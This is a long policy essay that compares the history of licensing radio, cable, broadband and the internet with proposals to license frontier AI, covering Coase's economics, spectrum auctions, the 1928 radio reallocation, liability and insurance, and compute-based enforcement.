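People who took part in the events of 1996 still disagree about what made the internet succeed. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, credits an active government that forced incumbents to open their networks. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, replies that Congress aimed its detailed rules at telephone and cable companies, and that the internet did well because it largely escaped them. Mark Jamison adds that the network-sharing rules mostly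 produced lawsuits.

Hundt and Jamison carry this disagreement over to AI. Hundt wants an Artificial Intelligence Commission modeled partly on the FCC of the 1990s, though he regrets that officials of the time didn't foresee how powerful a few online platforms would become. Jamison expects such a commission to write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry. Hundt's FCC licensed the new digital cellular companies but not ISPs, so someone could cite it as a model for licensing AI companies or for leaving them unlicensed.

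### Restraint or intervention

Oxman credits the FCC with three decades of deliberate restraint, beginning with Computer I. Blevins thinks the Computer Inquiries get far too much of the credit. In the comments of the 1960s, he points out, computer users complained mainly about slow lines, high prices and AT&T's restrictions, and the FCC left all of these to other proceedings, such as *Carterfone* and the MCI case. The results were visible by 1979, a year before Computer II, when a trade association reported that hundreds of companies were making modems, terminals and similar equipment. On this view, Computer II recognized a market that had already developed.

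Blevins also sees little restraint in the decision to leave data processing alone, since nobody had ever regulated it and the early commenters all opposed doing so. He looked for proposals to deregulate the lines themselves and found none, even from telephone companies.

He does credit the first inquiry with putting users' complaints about AT&T on the public record, an effect that others had missed. In 1968 MCI asked the FCC to take official notice of those comments as proof that the country needed a new kind of carrier, and the FCC cited them when it opened the market in 1971.

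Blevins's case is strong on what made data networks grow, but weaker on why nobody needed permission to run an online service. In its tentative decision of 1979, the FCC proposed to keep regulating enhanced services that were a form of communication and to require their providers to file tariffs. It dropped the plan in its 1980 Computer II decision because it concluded that any line between these and other enhanced services would soon break down. Blevins takes this as a sign that technology had left the FCC no choice. Perhaps it had, but if the FCC had kept to its plan, email services and later ISPs might well have needed its approval, so Computer II was probably decisive on the question of licensing.

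The same episode fits poorly with Oxman's view that the FCC followed a settled principle of restraint, since an agency with such a principle would be unlikely to have proposed the 1979 rules. The FCC seems to have reached its policy partly because it couldn't define a workable alternative.

Both authors also had a stake in the argument. Oxman was an FCC lawyer who wrote while the agency was under pressure to regulate internet service over cable, and Blevins supports network neutrality and uses the history to defend it. Blevins admits that the effects of Computer II in the 1980s and 1990s are hard to isolate, because the breakup of AT&T came at almost the same time and put stricter limits on the local telephone companies.

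They agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Oxman also lists *Carterfone*, the duty to sell lines to competitors and the subsidies that helped put a telephone in 94% of American homes. Anyone who cites the early internet as a success without regulation leaves out the telephone lines. The internet had no license of its own, but it reached people over one of the most heavily regulated networks in the country.

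### Countries that licensed the internet

A simpler explanation for why the internet was not licensed is technical. Websites don't interfere with each other, and opening one leaves no less room for others, so a licensing authority would have nothing to ration. Other countries had the same technology, so this explanation can be tested against what they did.

China began licensing websites in 2000. Under the State Council's measures on internet information services, a commercial site needs a license from the telecommunications authorities, and a non-commercial site must file its details with them. News sites need separate approval. Companies that connect sites to the internet may not serve a site that has not met these requirements.

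Singapore has used a lighter system since 1996, when its broadcasting regulator issued a "class license" that automatically covers online content providers as long as they follow its conditions. The regulator also required ISPs and some political and religious sites to register. In 2013 it added individual licenses for news sites with at least 50,000 visitors a month from Singapore. These sites must post a bond of 50,000 Singapore dollars and remove prohibited content within 24 hours of being told to.

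India licensed internet providers but not websites. A state-owned company had a monopoly on public internet access from 1995, and when the government let private ISPs compete in 1998, each needed a license. The government's power to require licenses came from an 1885 telegraph law.

So the absence of interference cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have mattered in the United States, where would-be regulators could not use the argument that had worked for radio. But the governments that did require licenses had other reasons to want them, such as controlling news or who sold access. Existing laws also differed between countries. Singapore treated the internet as a kind of broadcasting and India as a kind of telegraph, whereas the FCC treated it as a use of computers, which it had never regulated.

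*Radio's Lessons For the Internet* similarly argues that the internet's abundance would not necessarily protect it from government control in the United States, because American officials had used radio licenses to control who could broadcast and what they could say, as well as to prevent interference. The article warned that an online disaster could lead to regulation of the internet, as the sinking of the *Titanic* had for radio. Since then, criminals have used the internet to shut down hospitals and a major fuel pipeline, but Congress still has not required a license to go online. A disaster may lead to licensing only if it happens while the law is unsettled.

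Even with radio, where signals physically interfere, governments had some choice in how to regulate. Galbi (2002), in *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation*, points out that Europe managed without a single national regulator, which American lawyers of the late 1920s described as a plain necessity. European governments negotiated a shared frequency plan, and in 1929, 72 of their 209 stations were ignoring it. Listeners put up with more interference as a result, but broadcasting survived.

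### Network neutrality and the 2025 ruling

The regulated layer under the internet began to disappear when people switched from dial-up to broadband. In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005, and the FCC then did the same for broadband over telephone lines. The line and the internet service were now a single, mostly unregulated product, and the line's owner no longer had to sell access to it to rival ISPs.

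Supporters of network neutrality wanted to restore part of the old arrangement by barring broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic for their own benefit. The FCC adopted principles to this effect in 2005 and rebuked Comcast for interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing service, but in 2010 an appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to issue that rebuke. The FCC issued formal rules later that year. In 2014 the same court struck down most of them because they treated broadband companies as common carriers even though the FCC did not classify the companies that way.

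Wheeler, by then the FCC's chairman, at first looked for a compromise. After four million public comments and an appeal from President Obama, the FCC voted 3–2 in February 2015 to put broadband under Title II. An essay published that year by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the FCC had documented only four cases of bad behavior by 2010. The essay predicted that new competitors would stop entering the market, and quoted Jeff Pulver, an internet telephone entrepreneur, who feared that innovators would think they needed the FCC's permission.

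The 2015 order did not require permission to start an ISP, because the FCC waived the part of Title II that requires carriers to get approval for new lines. An appeals court upheld the order in 2016. The FCC voted to repeal it in 2017 under a new chairman, and the rules lapsed in 2018, too soon to test the essay's predictions properly.

In April 2024 the FCC restored the rules, and this time it kept the approval requirement. It automatically approved every broadband provider except a few Chinese-owned companies, which it had already barred from telephone service on national security grounds. This was the closest the United States has come to licensing internet access. The arrangement was quite close to Singapore's class license, since providers received approval by default but the agency could deny it to a named company.

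The order never took effect. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down on 2 January 2025. The judges held that broadband is an information service under the 1996 Act, so the FCC cannot apply Title II to it. They did not have to defer to the FCC's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court had ended that practice six months earlier. Congress could still change the definition, and states can make their own rules, as California did in 2018. But federal law now doesn't require broadband companies to obtain a license, or to serve competing ISPs the way telephone companies had to in the dial-up years.

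## Economic theory on whether scarcity justifies a license

The internet clearly had enough room for everyone who wanted a website. The economist Ronald Coase thought scarcity was a poor reason for licensing even radio. The hearings of the 1920s contradict much of what he believed about Congress, but his economic argument doesn't depend on that history, and it helps to show whether scarcity could justify a license for AI.

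### Coase's argument

In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, defended the FCC's power to judge programs when it awarded licenses. Only so many stations could operate without interfering with each other, and he asked how else the commission could choose between two applicants for the same frequency. He meant the question rhetorically, according to a Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book *The Political Spectrum*. Coase answered it in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) by proposing to sell the frequency to the highest bidder.

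He began by observing that almost everything people use is scarce, including land and labor. Something has to determine who gets a scarce resource, and in the American economy it is usually the price. Those who value the resource most buy it, and everyone else uses less of it or finds a substitute.

Coase thought radio interference was no different from any other conflict between two uses of the same thing. Moss and Fein quote his example of one person growing wheat on a plot of land where others park their cars. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reprints a longer version, in which one person plants a crop, another builds a house on it, and a third tears down the house to make a parking lot. Coase agreed that this would be chaos, but he blamed the lack of property rights. Once someone owns the land, the others must pay the owner to use it. The government then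 only has to define the rights and provide courts to settle disputes.

Owners of frequencies could also trade. One station might sell its evening hours to another, or accept money to reduce its power. Coase concluded that regulators were wrong to try to minimize interference, and that the aim "should be to maximize output". Suppose a stronger signal would bring a station 50,000 new listeners but spoil reception for 500 of its neighbor's listeners. A ban on the stronger signal would protect the 500 but prevent the 50,000 from hearing the station. If the stations owned their frequencies, the first could probably pay its neighbor to accept the interference.

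Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed selling frequencies before Coase did, in 1951, after reading a book on how a socialist economy might use prices. Coase added an explanation of why an agency would do worse than a market. The FCC had no prices from which to judge whether a frequency was worth more to a taxi company or an oil company, and it could never know as much about each business as the people running it.

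Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, stress that Coase never assumed that markets were free to run. Regulators and markets both cost money and both make mistakes, so someone who wants to replace a market has to show that the regulator would do better. (They wrote the article for a conference in Coase's honor, and it is not a neutral assessment.)

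Critics reply that rights to a frequency are much harder to define than rights to land. AM signals can travel hundreds of miles at night, and telecommunications policy experts Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser counted as many as seven dimensions for measuring a right to transmit. Hazlett and his co-authors answer that the FCC has to deal with the same physics. They are right, but lawsuits among thousands of owners could still cost more than one agency preventing interference.

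### Auctions since 1994

The FCC resisted auctioning licenses for decades. When one commissioner took up the idea in the 1970s, two colleagues gave it the same odds as the Easter Bunny winning the Preakness, a horse race. In 1981 Congress let the FCC award licenses by lottery instead of by comparing applicants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026), some winners never meant to provide a service and only wanted to resell their licenses at a large profit.

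Congress authorized auctions in 1993. The FCC held the first in July 1994 and sold ten paging licenses for $617 million, as its list of *Completed Spectrum Auctions* shows. A sale of 99 mobile telephone licenses raised $7 billion the following March. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. Its general authority to hold them lapsed in March 2023, but Congress restored it in July 2025 and expects more than $85 billion from new sales by 2034.

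These sales disproved the claim that nobody could sell frequencies and showed that officials could hand out licenses without comparing applicants' merits. They don't prove that buyers always put the licenses to good use. The paging licenses never became profitable, because mobile phones were about to replace pagers. In a later auction, two bidders won more than 700 licenses and then defaulted on 197, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*. The FCC finally auctioned 200 licenses in those bands in 2026, for more than $3.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*.

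The auctions tested only part of what Coase proposed, because the FCC still decides what most bands are for. Hazlett said in an interview with Tews (2026), *Does Our Spectrum System Need to Be Revamped?*, that television stations could not leave the television business and start a wireless telephone company on the same frequencies. Auction bids also leave out some kinds of value. The International Center for Law & Economics points out in *The Invisible Infrastructure* that no single company owns the frequencies Wi-Fi uses, so no bid could reflect what they are worth to everyone with a router.

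The winner of an auction still needs a license, which can come with conditions such as a deadline for building a network. So even if Coase was right, he showed only that scarcity is no reason for officials to pick the licensees. There could be other reasons to require a license.

### A market with few voices

Moss and Fein object that Coase was solving the wrong problem. To an economist, a shortage is over once everyone willing to pay the going price can buy what they want. They point out that a market in votes would end any shortage of votes in this sense, because people who cared about the result would buy from people who didn't. Few would want to hold elections that way. Similarly, an auction of ten frequencies in a city would end the shortage even if one company bought all ten. Frankfurter had described a smaller case in 1943, in which one man obtains both of a town's stations and runs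 the same service on each.

This is a good objection to an unrestricted market, but it supports limits on ownership better than it supports the public-interest standard. A government can sell frequencies and limit how many each buyer may hold, which would solve the problem in Frankfurter's town without anyone having to judge programs.

The early auctions are weak evidence on this question. Nationwide mobile carriers have dominated the bidding, which suggests that auctions can concentrate ownership. But mobile carriers don't choose what their customers say, and Congress left broadcasting licenses out of the 1993 law. Moss and Fein themselves accept that if the internet has ended the shortage of channels, the traditional case for regulation "might now be defunct".

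### Spectrum, compute and weights

Training a frontier model takes large amounts of two scarce resources, chips and electricity. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that by 2030 a developer might train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. This would take tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The table compares compute and model weights with spectrum.

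| | Spectrum | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two people use it at once? | Not on the same frequency in the same place, unless they coordinate | Only by dividing the chips' capacity | Yes, if each has a copy and hardware |
| Does a higher price bring more of it? | No, but better equipment can fit in more users | Yes, after a delay for new factories and power plants | Copies cost almost nothing |
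| Who decides who gets it? | The FCC, often by auction | Mostly the sellers, through prices and contracts | The developer, until it publishes the weights |

Broadcasters wanted more frequencies than there were partly because the government gave them away, whereas chip makers charge for chips. A developer that can't get enough chips faces a high price or a waiting list, and a license would not increase the supply. High prices can't create new frequencies, but they do give manufacturers a reason to build more chip factories. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips for national security, not to ration them.

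Electricity is less clear-cut, because regulators set many of the prices and a new data center can wait years for a grid connection. This may justify changing how utilities connect large customers, but it doesn't justify licensing AI in particular, since other large customers, such as steel mills, have the same problem.

Model weights are even less like spectrum. Transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, but a thousand companies can run copies of the same model without affecting each other. Weights are scarce only when the developer keeps them secret or the law restricts who may have them. The International Center for Law & Economics distinguishes technical scarcity in radio, which comes from physical limits, from legal scarcity, which comes from the rules about who may transmit. A cap on the number of frontier developers would create legal scarcity in a field with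 no comparable physical limit.

Two developers who bid for the same chips may raise each other's costs, as two bakers do when they buy flour, but their training runs don't interfere with each other the way radio signals on the same frequency do. AI therefore lacks even the conflict that Coase's opponents thought made radio special, so the scarcity rationale for licensing applies poorly to it.

Moss and Fein's concern applies better to AI. If most people got their news and advice from three or four models, the companies that owned them might have the kind of influence that members of Congress feared in the 1920s. But cost is the main limit on the number of frontier developers, and requiring a license would probably raise it. Antitrust law, or a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, would address the concern more directly.

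### Harm to third parties

The better economic argument for an AI license is that a model can harm people who are neither the developer nor its customers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model. Economists call such harm an externality. A developer that considers only its own costs and revenues will spend too little on preventing it.

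Coase's later paper, *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), excerpted by Teaching American History, complicates this argument. Coase discussed cattle that stray onto a neighbor's land and eat the crops. He called the problem reciprocal because protecting the farmer's crops means harming the rancher. Restrictions on AI would also harm people, such as patients who have to wait longer for a new drug. Justifying those restrictions therefore requires comparing the harm they would cause with the harm AI might cause without them.

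But the farmer and the rancher know each other and can negotiate. A developer can't negotiate with everyone an accident might affect, and most of those people don't know they are at risk. Coase's solution for radio relied on owners being able to make deals at a reasonable cost, as two neighboring stations can, so it fails when a developer would have to bargain with several million strangers.

The usual remedy is liability. A developer that has to pay for all the damage it causes will count that damage among its own costs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that liability is unlikely to work because the possible harms are too hard to predict. This is only partly convincing, since licensing officials can't predict them either. The argument works if applying for a license produces new information, for example through tests that the developer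 wouldn't otherwise pay for.

Liability also fails when the developer is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are smaller than the damage. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a firm will disregard any liability it can't pay.

Suppose that a developer has $20 billion in assets and that its next model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Extra testing would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance to 0.2%. (These numbers are invented.)

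- For society, expected damage falls from $5 billion to $1 billion. The testing saves $4 billion and costs $1 billion, so it is well worth doing.
- The developer can't lose more than its $20 billion. Its expected loss falls from $200 million to $40 million, so it would be spending $1 billion to save $160 million.

The developer therefore skips the tests, even if every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes. The tests would be worth paying for only if the developer had at least $125 billion to lose, since 0.8% of $125 billion is $1 billion.

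This example shows how the problem could arise, but not how common it is. Google's parent company is worth far more than $125 billion, so the threat of lawsuits might be enough to make it run the tests. The threat would not be enough if the company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Some developers would also test to protect their reputations.

A government could also close the gap with compulsory insurance. Cristian Trout proposed this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), using nuclear power as a model. Developers would be liable up to a cap well above what they could pay, and would have to insure that liability. If the imaginary developer had to buy $200 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected payout, testing would reduce the premium from $2 billion to $400 million. The $1.6 billion saving is more than the tests cost, so the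 developer would run them.

For this to work, the insurer must be able to check that the tests took place and must have $200 billion. Insurance policies typically exclude such catastrophic risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore prefers a specialized insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the few major developers, and expects that it won't appear unless the government requires insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it didn't fund the research. The paper doesn't compare the plan with licensing in any depth, but the two may be similar in practice, because if developers can't legally operate without insurance, an insurer that turns one down has much the same power as a licensing agency.

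Damages and insurance are inadequate remedies for harm that can't be undone, such as deaths. This is a reason to check a model before its release. If a developer delays a safe model by three months, the public loses three months of benefits, whereas a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The reason is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who dies before a treatment arrives.

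All this supports acting before the harm occurs, but not necessarily through a license. Inspectors could enforce a safety standard without anyone having to apply for permission. A license has a clear advantage mainly when a single violation could be catastrophic, because a fine afterward would come too late. How often that is true of AI depends on probabilities that economists can't derive from theory.

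### Compute as a point of enforcement

Supporters of AI licensing often focus on compute because it is easy to find and count. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, fewer than supply any good covered by nuclear export controls. Governments could eventually require approval for the largest training runs and keep companies that refused to comply from accumulating the chips.

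This claim explains how a government could enforce a license, but gives no reason to require one. England began taxing houses by their windows in 1696, partly because an assessor could count them from the street, even though people did not consider windows scarce or dangerous.

Scarcity matters to Belfield's plan because a government can use access to chips as leverage only while companies have trouble getting them elsewhere. More plentiful chips would make a license harder to enforce but would leave the dangers of AI in place or increase them, whereas more available frequencies would have weakened the case for licensing radio.

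Radio regulators also had help from the public. An unlicensed station interferes with other people's reception, so listeners complain and engineers can trace the signal. Training a model without permission causes no such interference, so officials would have to detect it from chip sales, power use and the size of data centers.

These clues may not last. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the largest training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with running trained models, since many small deployments could together use as much compute as one very large one without any being big enough to notice.

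## Counts and insiders' accounts of who gained from radio licenses

In August 1928 the Federal Radio Commission ordered nearly every station in the country to change frequency, and it had to decide which stations deserved the best frequencies. Within a few years two networks dominated the air and most nonprofit stations had closed. This is a serious warning for AI if licensing caused it, but national advertising, patent fights and the Depression all came in the same decade and may also have contributed.

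### General Order 40

In July 1927, 698 stations shared 90 channels, according to the commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928). The commission had noted in its minutes that May that interference would continue unless at least 400 stations closed, but during its first year it mostly moved stations around. In an explanation quoted in *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, Commissioner Eugene Sykes told a House committee that refusing even 150 or 200 licenses would have tied up the whole band in lawsuits.

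Southern and western members of Congress complained that the commission favored big eastern broadcasters. In March 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which required the commission to divide licenses, frequencies, hours and power equally among five zones of the country. In May the commission ordered 164 stations to prove that they served the public interest, and it held two weeks of hearings in Washington in July. Of these stations, 81 were unharmed, 62 closed, and the rest merged, went on probation or had their power reduced.

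A licensing agency can reduce the number of license holders without refusing many of them. The Federal Radio Commission itself shut only 26 of those 62. Another 32 failed to defend themselves and four gave up their licenses. Some had probably stopped broadcasting already, but the commission acknowledged that the hearings had put many small stations to "considerable expense and effort".

In its rulings, the commission said it wanted some channels to go to stations with enough equipment and money to cover a large territory, because only these could reach remote farms. It disliked duplicated programs and saw little point in a city station playing phonograph records that listeners could buy. WCRW in Chicago filled 75% of its hours with records, and the commission cut its power from 500 watts to 100. WTRL in New Jersey, which kept its equipment in a room used for raising dogs, lost its license.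 But the commission renewed the license of WEVD, a New York station named after the socialist Eugene V. Debs, and said it would not act against a station for speaking for a substantial political or religious minority.

General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, built these preferences into a plan for the whole band. It created 40 clear channels, eight for each zone, and generally allowed only one station on each at night. Most of these stations could eventually use 50,000 watts. Another 44 channels were regional, and most had a limit of 1,000 watts. The remaining six were local channels with a limit of 100 watts, and the commission put about 250 stations on them.

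According to *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991), three commissioners with close ties to the industry worked out the plan in unpublicized meetings with commercial broadcasters and engineers, many of whom worked for those broadcasters. But according to the commission's own account, it also held a well-attended hearing in April, at which the broadcasters' association asked for as little change as possible. A conference of engineers had already asked for 50 clear channels, more than the commission adopted. So commercial broadcasters didn't simply dictate the plan, although they gained a great deal from it.

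The ranking could still change after the order, because licenses ran for three months, and when one expired, anybody could challenge the station for its frequency. The commission usually made the rivals share the frequency and gave most of the hours to the one it thought worthier. The other often couldn't survive on the remaining hours. By the autumn of 1929 there were over 100 fewer stations, though the commission had turned down few renewals outright.

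In its next annual report the commission defended its preference for commercial stations. It argued that they provided a "general public service" because they had to broadcast what listeners wanted. It called stations run by colleges, churches and other groups "propaganda" stations, but said it meant no insult. Its reason, quoted in an FCC staff paper by Ismail (2010), was that there was "not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought". The commission was using the scarcity rationale to rank applicants. It could just as easily have argued that scarcity was a reason to reserve some channels for groups the market wouldn't serve.

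### What the counts measure

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations affiliated with NBC or CBS | 6.4% (1927) | 30% (1931) | McChesney |
| Stations affiliated with any network | 30% (1935) | 79% (1945) | American Historical Association |
| Clear channels with an NBC or CBS station | | 37 of 40 (about 1931) | McChesney |
| College and university stations | about 100 (1927) | fewer than 50 (1930) | McChesney |
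| All nonprofit stations | about 200 (1927) | less than a third of that (1933) | McChesney |
| Nonprofit share of air time | | 2% (1934) | Frost (1937), cited by McChesney |

A simple count of stations understates the networks' share of broadcasting, because their affiliates transmitted at higher power and for longer hours. Taking both into account, McChesney puts NBC and CBS at nearly 70% of American broadcasting by 1931.

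Legal writers also say that network affiliates had 21 of 24 clear channels. The total of 24 doesn't match General Order 40, which created 40 clear channels. It may refer to an earlier order from November 1927, under which the commission tried to clear 25 channels, or to a narrower class of station. Either way, the networks had about nine-tenths of the best channels.

The 2% figure is harder to interpret because McChesney, who credits it to a 1937 study by S. E. Frost, doesn't specify whether it counts only hours or also weights them by station power. Nonprofit stations still made up about a tenth of all stations in 1933. If the figure counts only hours, the typical nonprofit station was on the air about a fifth as long as the average station, but the gap in hours was smaller if the figure also counts power.

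Sources also disagree about how many stations were nonprofit to begin with. McChesney estimates that nonprofit groups ran about two-fifths of stations in 1925. Ismail writes that only 4.3% of stations in 1926 were "commercial broadcasters", and that colleges, unions and civic groups owned the vast majority in the early 1920s. The two probably define "commercial" differently. Many stations belonged to newspapers, department stores and radio makers, which broadcast for publicity and didn't expect the station itself to make money. Ismail probably doesn't count these as commercial. McChesney's estimate is therefore the better baseline, and by that measure nonprofit broadcasting fell from a large minority to almost nothing.

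### Licensing and the other causes

Part of the decline came before the commission existed. The number of college stations fell from hundreds in the mid-1920s to only about 100 by 1927. Hoover's department was partly responsible, because it favored large stations and then stopped issuing licenses. But running a station was also expensive, and many colleges would probably have given up anyway.

Patents added to the expense. From 1923 AT&T demanded that stations pay $4 per watt to use its inventions, with a minimum of $500 and a maximum of $3,000, so a 750-watt station owed as much as a 50,000-watt one. Patents also shaped NBC, which RCA and its partners founded in 1926 after settling a patent dispute with AT&T. But patents don't explain the rise of networks in general, because CBS had no comparable patents and by 1933 had 91 affiliates to NBC's 88.

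Advertising is a more convincing rival explanation. National radio advertising barely existed before 1928, but by 1934 it brought in $72 million a year. A college that sold no advertising couldn't compete with that. Networks also spread the cost of one program over many stations, which would have given them an advantage under almost any system. Network affiliation rose from 30% to 79% after 1935, while the number of stations was growing, so the 1928 reallocation can't explain much of the increase.

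But licensing and advertising reinforced each other. A clear channel gave a station the large audience that national advertisers wanted. McChesney describes a "vicious cycle" for other stations, in which the commission cut a nonprofit station's hours because it was poor, which made it poorer. Ismail points out that networks could have linked low-powered local stations by telephone line, so national advertising didn't require 40 clear channels. The commission had told small stations that duplicating programs was against the public interest, but it waived its own rule against broadcasting the same program on clear channels less than 300 miles apart, as Radio Broadcast reported at the time.

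The Depression came too late to have started the decline, because more than 100 stations had already gone by the autumn of 1929. But it may well have finished off many of the nonprofit stations that closed between 1930 and 1933, when their owners had less to spend. The counts don't show how much of that loss was due to the Depression and how much to the commission.

*The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* raises another possibility, that nonprofit stations couldn't afford the equipment needed to meet new technical standards. Licensing would still have hurt these stations, but through the cost of meeting its conditions rather than any preference for commercial stations.

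Comparisons with other regulators are more useful than the timing. Britain and Canada also controlled who could broadcast, and both chose nonprofit systems. In the United States, the Senate voted 42–23 in May 1934 against reserving a quarter of radio channels for nonprofit stations. Yet in 1952 the FCC reserved television channels for education, over the objections of commercial broadcasters, and by 2001 there were more than 370 public television stations. Licensing gave officials the power to choose, and the result depended on how they used it. The fate of nonprofit radio is therefore good evidence against ranking applicants by their money and equipment, but weak evidence against licensing in general.

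### Limits on cable television

Cable companies began around 1950 by carrying broadcast television over wires to homes with poor reception. A wire doesn't use up the airwaves, so cable could have ended the shortage of channels. At first the FCC supported cable's growth. By 1966 more than a million of the country's 60 million homes had cable, and the FCC began to see cable as a threat to the stations it had licensed.

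That year it ordered cable systems to carry every local station. It also barred them from showing a distant station's program within 15 days of a local station airing it. In 1972 it limited how many distant stations a system could bring in, depending on the size of the market, and required systems with at least 3,500 subscribers to produce some of their own programs.

Hazlett saw this as circular, because the government had regulated broadcasting on the grounds that channels were scarce and was now restricting cable, which would have made them plentiful. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, read the passage aloud at a Cato Institute forum and agreed that the agency had suppressed cable at consumers' expense.

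The criticism is fair, but the FCC also wanted to protect struggling newcomers, particularly stations on the UHF channels it had opened in 1952. Most television sets couldn't receive these stations without an extra tuner. The FCC had created the problem by making them compete in the same cities as established stations, so it was partly defending its own earlier plan. Economic studies then suggested that cable might help UHF stations by reducing their disadvantage in reception. The FCC removed most of the limits between 1974 and 1978, and in 1977 a federal court rejected its argument that cable's effect on broadcasting gave it the authority to impose them.

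An AI licensing agency could face the same temptation with open-weight models, which let newcomers compete without paying for a frontier training run. It might restrict them to protect the companies it had licensed, but it could also have a real safety reason, since nobody can recall a published model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive explained the restrictions, whereas cable television posed no danger that regulators could have used as an excuse.

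### Wheeler's account and its limits

Before Wheeler chaired the FCC, he led the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries. In his 2024 commentary for Brookings, he recalled that broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop these duties, while license holders kept their exclusive use of the airwaves and used the profits to gain political power. He described the licensing he had witnessed as anti-competitive, anti-innovative and "incumbent-enriching".

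Wheeler concluded that behavioral rules for AI should apply to everyone who offers it, rather than being conditions attached to a "golden ticket" for a few large developers.

Wheeler's testimony is valuable for showing how license holders behave once they have something to protect, but he gives no figures, and the licenses he describes are exclusive because of interference. A television license was valuable because nobody else could use the channel. Many of the FCC's three million licenses aren't exclusive. The FCC doesn't limit the number of amateur radio operators, who pass an exam, share their frequencies and don't get rich from their licenses.

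A safety license for AI could work the same way. An agency would publish its tests and license every developer that passed, so a license would have little scarcity value. This would answer much of Wheeler's objection, as long as the tests were fixed in advance and smaller companies could afford them. But even without a formal cap on licenses, an agency can favor large applicants if, as in the hearings of 1928, it applies a vague public-interest standard or proving compliance takes weeks of work by lawyers and experts.

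Wheeler also argues that an AI license would be impractical because powerful open-weight models are free to download, so people could work without permission, as pirate radio stations do. This is in tension with his first argument, because if anyone can build a good rival product from a free model, a license won't give large developers much protection. Both arguments can hold only if the license protects companies at the frontier while leaving an active market below it.

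The internet also weakens the case that licenses cause concentration, because a few companies came to dominate it without licenses to keep competitors out. Google and Facebook began as upstarts and needed no permission to take on larger companies. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes how the big platforms then built closed systems, bought other companies and favored their own services. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google, which handled nearly 90% of general search queries, had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market.

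Open entry may still have shortened the dominance of internet companies. In November 2025 another federal judge ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, did not currently have a monopoly in social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. Neither had needed an official to find that the public required another video service. In American television, no lasting fourth network competed with ABC, CBS and NBC until the late 1980s. Ismail attributes this largely to the FCC's choice of low-powered local stations over regional ones, which could have given most of the country as many as seven channels. The industries are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that licenses do more to preserve concentration than to create it.

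### AI companies' support for licensing

Soon after Altman called for licenses in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called more broadly for regulation. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators. Meta had its own commercial interest in the dispute because it was giving its models away.

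By 2025 the leading developers had become less supportive of licensing. Altman spoke less favorably of it in the Senate, and OpenAI was asking for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier law, which requires developers to disclose information but not to get permission.

OpenAI's retreat from licensing is some evidence against the charge that it wanted licenses mainly to block rivals. A company with that motive should have wanted licensing more as competition grew. The broadcasters' association, for example, asked for a public-interest test in 1925 and was still fighting to preserve the resulting system in 1934. But politics had also changed by 2025, and a company might drop a plan it no longer expected to succeed. Altman's proposal would have bound OpenAI too, though OpenAI was better prepared than most companies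 to comply.

Whether a license would shut out rivals depends partly on its cost. A rough calculation is possible for the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier, which takes 25,000 chips about 116 days. That is roughly 70 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Suppose that compliance takes 50 people at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. (The rental price and the compliance costs are assumptions, not estimates from a real licensing system.)

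On these numbers, compliance adds about 14% to the computing cost of a developer that does one such run a year. That burden would hardly stop a company that can pay for the chips. A developer whose run is a tenth the size would spend $14 million on computing and $20 million on compliance, which could well drive it out of the market. Thresholds like California's and New York's would exempt that developer. The objection that licensing shuts out rivals is therefore much stronger against a license that covers small developers than against one limited to the frontier.

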